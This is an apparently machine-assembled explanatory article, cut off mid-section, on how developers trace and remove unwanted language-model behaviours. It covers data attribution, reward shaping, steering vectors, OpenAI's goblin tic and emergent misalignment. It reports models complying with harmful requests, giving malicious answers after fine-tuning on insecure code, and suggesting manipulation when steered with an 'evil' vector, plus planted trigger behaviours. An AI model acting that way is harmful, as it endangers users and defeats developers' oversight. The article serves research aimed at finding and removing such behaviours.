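# Changing a Trained Model's Behaviour Through Its Training Data, Its Objective or Its Internal Features

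## Where in training and inside a model its behaviour can be changed

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Developers choose the data and the training procedure but don't set the weights by hand, and models end up with unwanted habits. Some flatter their users, some comply with harmful requests, and some overuse bold type. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to accidental patterns in the data. When a property happens to accompany the responses that training rewards, the model learns it along with what the developers meant to teach.

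To remove such a habit, a developer has to change the training data, the score that training maximises, or the network's internal features. These options differ a good deal in cost, mostly because of how training runs.

### What each stage of training learns from

Few developers publish a complete training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI published one for its Olmo 3 family of open models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage. The figures below are for the version with 32 billion weights.

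**Pretraining** came first and used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The model predicts the next token at each position, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. A model that has also been through the later training stages answers in two sentences.

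**Mid-training** keeps the same prediction task but switches to selected material, which for Olmo was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so a habit that seems to come from those stages may have been learned earlier. After this material, the model was trained on a further 100 billion tokens to handle long documents.

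Everything after this is post-training. In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts, again token by token. Because it sees only responses to imitate, it gets no information about what to avoid.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** supplies that contrast. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the other. Lambert notes that for Olmo 3 the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The objective depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so both can fall. In practice they often do, with the rejected response's probability falling further, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

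In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for each one. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons of responses, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Either way, the reward is usually one number for the whole response, and developers cannot tell from that number which property of the response earned it.

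Training Olmo took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Base training took roughly 47 days and post-training took nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. A full set of trial runs for DPO took about 18 hours. DPO can therefore be rerun overnight after some preference pairs are replaced, while changing the pretraining documents can mean weeks of training and then repeating every later stage.

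Small datasets can have large effects, which is one reason the origin of a behaviour is often hard to guess. Emergent misalignment, for example, is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious responses to prompts that had nothing to do with code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

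### Activations, features and adapters

A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list, of several thousand numbers. Researchers search activations for features, which are patterns they take to stand for a concept such as flattery or French. They usually assume that a feature is a direction, and that the further an activation extends along it, the more of the concept is present. This is a simplification, because networks also represent things in curved shapes that linear tools capture poorly, according to *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire.

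When a researcher already has examples with and without a concept, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts whether the concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies of whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. They caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present but does not show that the model uses it.

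A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sum comes close to the original activation. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, by reading the texts on which it is most active. Wang and colleagues worked with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. Bhalla and colleagues used about 65,000 for a smaller model, with around 128 active per token, and their SAE reproduced between 83% and 86% of the variance in the activations. Looking only at the features misses the rest. SAEs also tend to split one recognisable behaviour over several narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped theirs into clusters before interpreting them.

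Steering vectors go beyond reading and change what the model does. Lambert describes the recipe of Chen and colleagues (2025), which starts from nothing more than a trait's name and a short description:

1. Another language model writes pairs of instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. The target model responds under both kinds of instruction.
3. Researchers record the activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of each response.
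4. They take the mean over the responses with the trait and subtract the mean over the responses without it.

The difference is the steering vector:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

If activations had only three numbers, and their mean was (2, 5, 1) for responses with flattery and (2, 1, 0) for responses without it, subtracting the second mean from the first would give v = (0, 4, 1). The first number becomes zero because it is the same in both means. The subtraction also cancels topic, language and anything else that the two sets of responses have in common. Any difference that accompanies the trait remains, so if the flattering responses were also longer, the vector would partly represent length.

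To steer the model, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv for every token the model generates. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In Lambert's example of a vector for "evil", the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical at α = 0.5. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and harmful acts, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. The developer can also use v to measure the trait, because the extent of an activation along v indicates how strongly the trait is present.

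A LoRA adapter changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of added weights. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which holds 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has 131,072, less than 1%. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, developers can permanently add BA to the original weights, and the model then takes no more computation to run than it did before (*BaLoRA*, 2026). Many of the experiments on unwanted behaviour train adapters instead of the full set of weights.

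### The intervention points

An intervention point is where a developer makes a change. Internal features appear twice in the table because a developer can alter them during training or while the finished model is in use.

| Intervention point | What changes | When | Retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples or documents: removed, relabelled, rewritten or added | Before a training stage | Yes, from that stage on |
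| Training prompt | A request for the unwanted trait, dropped afterwards (inoculation prompting) | During training | Yes |
| Reward or loss | A score for a concept, added or subtracted (reward shaping) | During training | Yes |
| Internal features, in training | The unwanted trait's steering vector, added and later removed (preventative steering) | During training | Yes |
| Internal features, in use | A steering vector, added or subtracted at each token | After training | No |
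| Weights | Stored numbers: edited or set to zero | After training | No |

Two of these methods seem counterintuitive, because inoculation prompting involves asking the model for the behaviour the developer wants to remove, and preventative steering steers the model towards it. The mathematics that explains why they can work also applies to reward shaping and data filtering.

### How a reward raises several concepts at once

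Ordinary training teaches a model the unwanted traits of a text along with the wanted ones. Goodfire illustrates this problem with the example of a text in which a model solves arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. When the company broke down one training update by SAE feature, it found other traits too, including encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So".

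To see why, treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt a probability. Write p₀(y) for that probability before training and p(y) for the probability afterwards. Preference training and RL typically look for the policy that maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where r(y) is the reward and both averages run over responses drawn from the new policy. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they separate. This KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because a reward is only a rough stand-in for what people want. The number β sets how much each bit of movement costs.

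Lambert works out the best policy in full, and the argument is short. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) − r(y)/β

Now define a new distribution,

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

in which Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With q in place, the quantity to minimise becomes

average of log( p(y) / q(y) ) − log Z

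The term log Z is the same for every p, so only the KL divergence between p and q matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals q. The best policy is therefore q, which is the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. This operation is called an exponential tilt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

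DPO rearranges the same formula to solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + β log Z. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels in the difference between their rewards, which then depends only on probabilities that the model can compute. DPO assumes that the chance of preferring the chosen response rises with this difference along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, without needing a separate reward model.

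Because a tilt multiplies the probability a response already has, one that starts with almost none still has almost none afterwards, unless the reward for it is enormous. Bhalla and colleagues ran into this when they tried to plant odd traits in a model through DPO. Some of the traits were absent from the model to begin with, so they had to introduce the traits during SFT.

Suppose the reward is a sum of terms for separate concepts. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each concept contributes its own factor and raises the share of responses that have it. Take a model whose responses may be accurate or not and flattering or not, with the four combinations equally likely at the start. Accuracy and flattery each earn a reward of 1, and β is 1. The probability of a response with both properties is multiplied by e² (about 7.4), with one property by e (about 2.7), and with neither by 1. Rescaling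 the results gives the middle column below.

| Response | At the start | Both rewarded | Flattery term removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and flattering | 25% | 53.4% | 36.6% |
| Accurate only | 25% | 19.7% | 36.6% |
| Flattering only | 25% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| Neither | 25% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| **All flattering responses** | 50% | 73.1% | 50% |
| **All accurate responses** | 50% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

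Flattery rises from 50% to 73%, although the developers may have cared only about accuracy. Removing the flattery term from the reward keeps flattery at 50%, and accuracy still reaches 73%.

### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues call the removal of such a term "explaining away" and argue that several seemingly unrelated methods do it. Reward shaping does it directly. The developer scores each response for flattery, using a probe, an SAE feature or the extent of the activation along a steering vector, and subtracts λ times that score from the reward. The result depends on λ. In the example, subtracting half of the flattery reward leaves flattery at 62%, while subtracting twice the reward lowers it to 27%, well below where it began.

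Data filtering drops or downweights the examples in which a response was preferred for its flattery. In the remaining data, flattery no longer predicts which response is preferred.

Inoculation prompting changes how the model behaves at the start of training, while leaving the reward and the data unchanged. If 73% of the responses in the training data flatter and the model flatters 50% of the time, plain training would raise the model's rate to 73%. But if a prompt asking for flattery already raises the rate to 73%, the model matches the data in this respect before training starts, so training has no need to change the weights to make it flatter more. Once the developer removes the prompt, the rate should fall back to 50%. Preventative steering does the same thing with a steering vector instead of a prompt. Both methods rely on the temporary push staying separate from the lasting change to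 the weights, and whether it does has to be tested. The insecure-code work offers early evidence that it can. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course.

Blocking the lesson seems to be much less effective than accounting for it. One way to block it is to delete the part of each training update that points along the pirate direction. Goodfire reports that this fails because the data still favour pirate talk and the model learns to produce it another way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar failure, in which deleting a set of "persona" directions from the weight updates left broad misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 27.7% without any intervention. One would expect this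 from the tilt, since deleting part of an update does not change which policy is best.

The result in the table relies on Bhalla and colleagues' explicit assumption that the rewarded concepts are statistically independent. They are independent in the example, where an accurate response is no more likely to flatter than an inaccurate one. If the concepts are correlated, rewarding accuracy alone also changes how often responses flatter, so removing the flattery term no longer keeps flattery at 50%. The formula also describes the best possible policy, which a real training run does not fully reach.

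## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to its cause

OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, whatever the subject. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the company traced this habit from the first complaints to a reward used in training.

### The goblin case

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time.

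Mentions of the creatures became more frequent again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke them down by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. This explains some of the whimsy, but not why the rate kept rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause.

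OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. In terms of the exponential tilt, this reward included an unintended concept.

This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Reusing a model's outputs as training data can spread a tic further. Some of the playful responses that earn a high reward contain goblins, and when developers add those responses to the SFT data, the next model is more likely to mention goblins from the start. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified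 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same tic, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to using the prompt to suppress the behaviour. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt contained two copies of an instruction to avoid mentioning such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

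The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin mentions is strong but circumstantial, since OpenAI describes no training run in which it changed only that reward. The mentions were also easy to investigate because anyone can search for the word "goblin", whereas no keyword identifies flattery or compliance with harmful requests. Developers have traced subtler problems, though. *Where do LLM values come from* mentions Anthropic's 2025 finding that certain datasets had led its Claude model to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI.

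### Finding the stage

When there is no word to search for, an investigation usually has three steps. Developers first compare checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after each training stage to see where the behaviour appeared. They then compare outputs with and without the behaviour to learn what triggers it. Finally, they use data attribution to score the examples from the suspect stage by how much each probably contributed.

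In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with a 50-word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts. This compliance had therefore appeared during DPO, and a harmless formatting instruction triggered it.

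Comparing checkpoints can mislead if the earlier one barely works as an assistant. In a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee compared the mid-trained Olmo 3 model with a version they had fine-tuned on a small sample of its SFT data. The mid-trained model gave usable answers 14.5% of the time, and the fine-tuned one did so 49% of the time. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, the gap between the models narrowed for every behaviour and closed completely for some. Part of what the model seemed to have learned from SFT was therefore already present after mid-training.

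Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) controlled for the subject matter of the training data in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on sound advice from the same field. Comparing SAE features between the two versions of each model cancelled out changes that came from the subject matter. From the features that had changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested misalignment. Only 20% of these features produced misalignment when used for steering, and the size of a feature's change did not predict which ones would.

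### Four ways to score training examples

**Gradient-based influence** estimates how the model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more. Let L(z) be the loss on a training example z, and L(q) the loss on a query q, which is a prompt with a response that shows the behaviour. Training has found weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adding ε × L(z) to that average, where ε is a small number, moves the minimum by approximately

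Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The move lowers the loss on the query by ε times

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A high score means more training on z would make the query response more likely. The derivation assumes a single minimum, which large networks do not have. H has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would hold 49 billion billion numbers. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from much smaller matrices.

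To save computing resources, some methods leave out H and compare the two gradients directly. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that TracIn adds up their dot products over several checkpoints, while LESS uses the cosine of the angle between them so that large gradients do not dominate. Compressing each gradient reduces resource use further. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that one such method, LoRIF, extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights.

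All these methods need a loss for the behaviour, but a trait like malice has no obvious one. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes how to construct such a loss. The developer samples several responses to a prompt that brings out the trait, and a second language model scores each one. The library turns the scores into a loss using GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

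**Activation differences** can trace a behaviour to training data without gradients. Goodfire took 150 prompts on which the two OLMo 2 checkpoints disagreed and, using the SFT checkpoint's activations, subtracted the mean for the refusals from the mean for the harmful responses. This gave a vector for the harmful behaviour, built the same way as a steering vector. Goodfire then computed a vector for each preference pair in the DPO data by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's, again in the SFT checkpoint, and ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched the direction of the behaviour vector. Many of the top pairs looked mislabelled. In one, the chosen response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response was a refusal.

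**Probes** start from a description of the trait. Rosser and Lee had a larger Olmo model write responses with and without each behaviour, trained a probe on them, and applied it to every training document. (Goodfire also calls its averaged vector a probe, although it trained no classifier.)

The last option is to use a **language model as a judge** to read every example. Goodfire's judge rated how toxic the chosen and rejected responses in each pair were and ranked the pairs by the difference. Rosser and Lee's judge scored each document from −5 to 5 for its likely influence on the behaviour.

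Rosser and Lee tested the four methods on a known cause by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then flagged 6,000 documents. The table combines their results with Goodfire's costs for scoring 378,000 preference pairs.

| Method | Share of the bad documents found | Cost of scoring 378,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
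| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% (EK-FAC) | about $320 (LESS) |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | about $30 |
| Trained probe | 76.4% | no figure |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | $500 |
| Random choice | 50.3% | none |

The judge won easily, but risky financial advice is easy to recognise. A judge would have more trouble with data that cause a behaviour without resembling it. The $30 also excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Goodfire had to generate and grade 3.2 million responses, because it started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, both with and without the formatting instruction. Its gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not need them.

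A high score does not prove that an example caused the behaviour. After their steering experiments, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the misalignment features, and the top-ranked documents were full of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or the machine-written phrasing therefore seems to matter as well as the subject.

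Sometimes no small set of training examples may be responsible for a behaviour. For most of the broad habits that Rosser and Lee studied, such as presenting both sides of an issue, removing the flagged documents had no more effect than removing random ones. Fine-tuning only on coding problems brought out the same habits, though some, including the use of bold type, were weaker. Only refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that mid-training had already given the model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any supervised fine-tuning data would bring it out.

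### Why gradient scores follow wording

Gradient methods often pick out examples that share words or format with the query. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may score highly because of another feature that merely accompanies the property of interest.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. In one task, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when it appeared in 50 differently worded ones. Irrelevant documents in the same format as the query lowered this share further. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names in the queries also appeared in the right documents.

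Part of the problem is that standard methods average over all the tokens in a document, though only a few carry the fact. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, makes this worse. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log( p / (1 − p) ). For a token the model predicts with 99% confidence, the factor (1 − p) is 0.01, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact add almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues used the negative log-odds instead and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one setting with distracting documents, these changes raised the share of the right documents that the simplest gradient method found from 1% to 100%.

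### Replacing the query with a concept

Flattery can take countless forms, and any single flattering response also has a topic, a length and a format. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replaced the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let a(x) be the activation at one layer for a test input x, and let v be the concept's direction, which may be a steering vector, a probe or an SAE feature. The concept's strength is the dot product v·a(x), and the influence of a training example on it is

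influence(z, v) = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus sign makes the score positive when training on z strengthens the concept. Computing this takes as long as ordinary influence, but a series of simplifications leads from it to a simple probe score:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The score becomes −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ ∇L(z).
2. By the chain rule, each gradient equals a gradient with respect to the activation multiplied by a matrix that describes how the activation depends on the weights. Replace the product of the two matrices with the identity too. This leaves −v·g, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation.
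3. Training pushes the activation along −g. Assume that this is roughly the direction from the activation on the model's own response to the activation on the training response. The score is now v·(a_training − a_own), called the projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own response to get v·a_training, called the vector filter.

The only justification for the second step is speed, and the fourth loses information. Take the flattery vector (0, 4, 1) from the earlier example and a training response with the activation (2, 5, 1). The vector filter gives 0×2 + 4×5 + 1×1 = 21. If the model's own response to that prompt has the same activation, the projection difference is zero. Zero is more sensible because the model already flatters that much.

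On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence took 1,161, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then retraining it on subsets chosen by score. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence on all four. For a query about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out data about conspiracy theories and crime. The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with malicious opinions. On arithmetic with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes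 completely failed to identify the harmful examples.

Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the data look unlike the behaviour, and probes when the two are similar. Probes also need only the original model, so developers can score data before training on them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) extends the idea from one direction to a small linear model of refusal built on 75 SAE features.

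### Auditing preference data before training

All of this presupposes that somebody has noticed a behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for everything that a preference dataset was likely to teach, before any DPO took place. They examined Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo models, using SAE features from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The version that looks for concepts across the whole dataset works as follows:

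1. Run the SAE over both responses in every pair and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together into concepts. Then group pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response was chosen.
3. In each group of pairs, compute how much more often a concept's features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one.
4. Subtract the average of the same quantity over all other pairs.

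Suppose a feature appears only in the chosen response in 30% of a group's pairs and only in the rejected response in 10%. The difference is 20 percentage points. If the difference is 5 points in the rest of the dataset, the score is 15. Subtracting the 5 points matters because chosen responses may be longer, and longer responses activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

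A second version groups the pairs by prompt to examine what a model learns from each kind. It can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing harmless ones.

To check the predictions, they ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's responses changed. The dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-specific predictions accounted for 58%. Many prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to shift the model noticeably. The dataset-wide result is less impressive than it sounds because the same SAE was used for both the predictions and the measurements, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself.

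Separate tests confirmed some of the specific findings. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs in which the chosen response went along with a dangerous request because it was framed as fiction, and after DPO the model complied with more harmful requests. The model also added more links, almost all of them invented, when users asked about sensitive topics. Flattery did not increase overall, but it did increase in answers to pseudo-profound questions about physics, which an ordinary flattery test would probably miss. To test the audit on a known cause, the researchers added mentions of goblins to 5% of the training prompts. About half of the model's responses then mentioned goblins, and the audit found the cause.

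Goodfire, the authors' company, sells such tools and is building this one into Silico, its platform for designing models. It argues that reading the data with a language model gives only a guess at what training will teach, whereas features measure it. That claim calls for caution, because the judge beat both methods that read activations in Rosser and Lee's test. Bhalla and colleagues then used the flagged concepts to change the training itself, with mixed success.

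### When the model writes its own training data

Online RL has no fixed dataset to audit, because the model generates new responses, called rollouts, throughout training. Developers can still compare the rewards given to outputs with and without a behaviour, as OpenAI did. Finding the particular rollouts that taught the behaviour is harder. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reports that filtering rollouts by approximate attribution improves training with PPO, a common RL algorithm. But a filter can improve training without identifying what taught a given behaviour.

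Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested that directly with a planted behaviour. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights first learned from ten examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, a random half of the rollouts earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus. In an earlier, very similar set-up, removing such rollouts lowered the frequency of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect.

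The gradient methods did about as well as ranking rollouts by the size of the gradient, with no reference to the behaviour. About 40% of the rollouts that the gradient methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 39% to 42% for ranking by size and 9% by chance. In GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update, and the bonus made the rewards unequal. Large gradients therefore marked the steps in which the model was learning anything. Among those steps, every method performed at chance.

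Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response and found another confound. By then, between 82% and 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so the model assigned a low probability to responses without it. The average probability of a response's tokens identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the method ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in three training runs with identical settings, where chance is 50%. With new responses from the second model, its score fell from 62% to 53%, which was indistinguishable from chance. A paper reporting a single run could therefore have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

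In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone matched a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses, but not a target made by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. So far the result comes from one small model and one planted word, and nobody knows whether it extends to a trait like flattery, which is spread over a whole response.

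## Removing, relabelling or rewriting fine-tuning examples

A ranking of training examples by their likely influence is a prediction. To test it, developers change the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. They can delete an example, rewrite it or, in preference data, swap its labels so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one.

Changing fine-tuning data is attractive because retraining takes hours or days instead of weeks. These data may also determine much of how a model behaves. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes applying only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models were very similar to the released ones on tests of harmful compliance, cheating at coding tasks and difficult ethical choices. Google DeepMind does not claim that this holds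 for other model families.

Attempts to edit fine-tuning data have had very different results. Goodfire removed most of a harmful behaviour by editing 8% of a model's preference pairs. Rosser and Lee removed up to a quarter of a model's SFT examples, but for six out of seven habits this worked little better than removing examples at random.

### Compliance that came from preference pairs

OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that ended in a formatting instruction, and the effect was stronger in the 32B version. To measure the effect, Goodfire took 120 such requests from a public collection of real conversations, sampled 100 responses to each and had GPT-5-mini score them for harm.

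Goodfire then ranked the preference pairs by activation differences, averaging the activations at layer 20 of the SFT checkpoint over each response. Let b be the mean of 150 behaviour vectors, one per prompt, each of them the harmful response's average minus the refusal's. Let d be a preference pair's own vector, the chosen response's average minus the rejected response's. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

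score = b·d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

Here ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If b is (3, 0, 4) and d is (4, 0, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96. Swapping the pair's labels changes d to (−4, 0, −3) and the score to −0.96.

Goodfire tested whether b represented the right behaviour by using it as a steering vector on the SFT checkpoint. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction.

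The real scores ran from 0.59 to −0.63. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse, so the dataset encouraged both compliance and refusal. This inconsistency probably comes from how the Allen Institute built the data. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the best-graded answer became the chosen response. The rejected response was picked at random from the rest, so a refusal could end up as either the chosen or the rejected response.

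Goodfire edited the data in three ways and reran DPO each time. The reductions below are relative to a model retrained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Pairs affected | Fall in harmful responses | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 of 378,000 | 63% | No clear change in mathematics or instruction following |
| Swap the labels of the same pairs | 30,000 of 378,000 | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
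| Drop four of the 20 source models | Every pair with a response from one of them | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

It makes sense that swapping pairs did more than removing them, because a removed pair only stops pushing the model towards compliance, while a swapped pair pushes it towards refusal. In the earlier example with accuracy and flattery, removing pairs corresponds to taking the flattery term out of the reward, and swapping them corresponds to subtracting that term twice, which pushed flattery below its starting level.

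Swapping is also riskier, because it trains the model towards the opposite preference even when the original label was only questionable. Some of the top pairs involved requests that many people would find acceptable, such as a poem mocking a public figure. Goodfire reports in its main text that removal did not worsen results on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, but its appendix shows slightly more over-refusal after both removal and swapping.

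The 84% figure comes from a much cruder edit. Goodfire counted how often each source model's chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair involving one of the four worst models. If all 20 models contributed equally, that would discard about 37% of the dataset. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant that compared each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the closest match.

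Ranking by activations worked best when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the language-model judge and the gradient method did better for the smallest removals. Activation ranking was also the cheapest method once b was available. Every edit still needs its own DPO run, and Rosser and Lee spent more time and money on retraining than on all the scoring.

### Habits that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee worked with a cheap imitation of OLMo 3's SFT stage. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on the mid-trained model with 7 billion weights, using about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the published SFT data. They then picked seven habits that were more common after this training:

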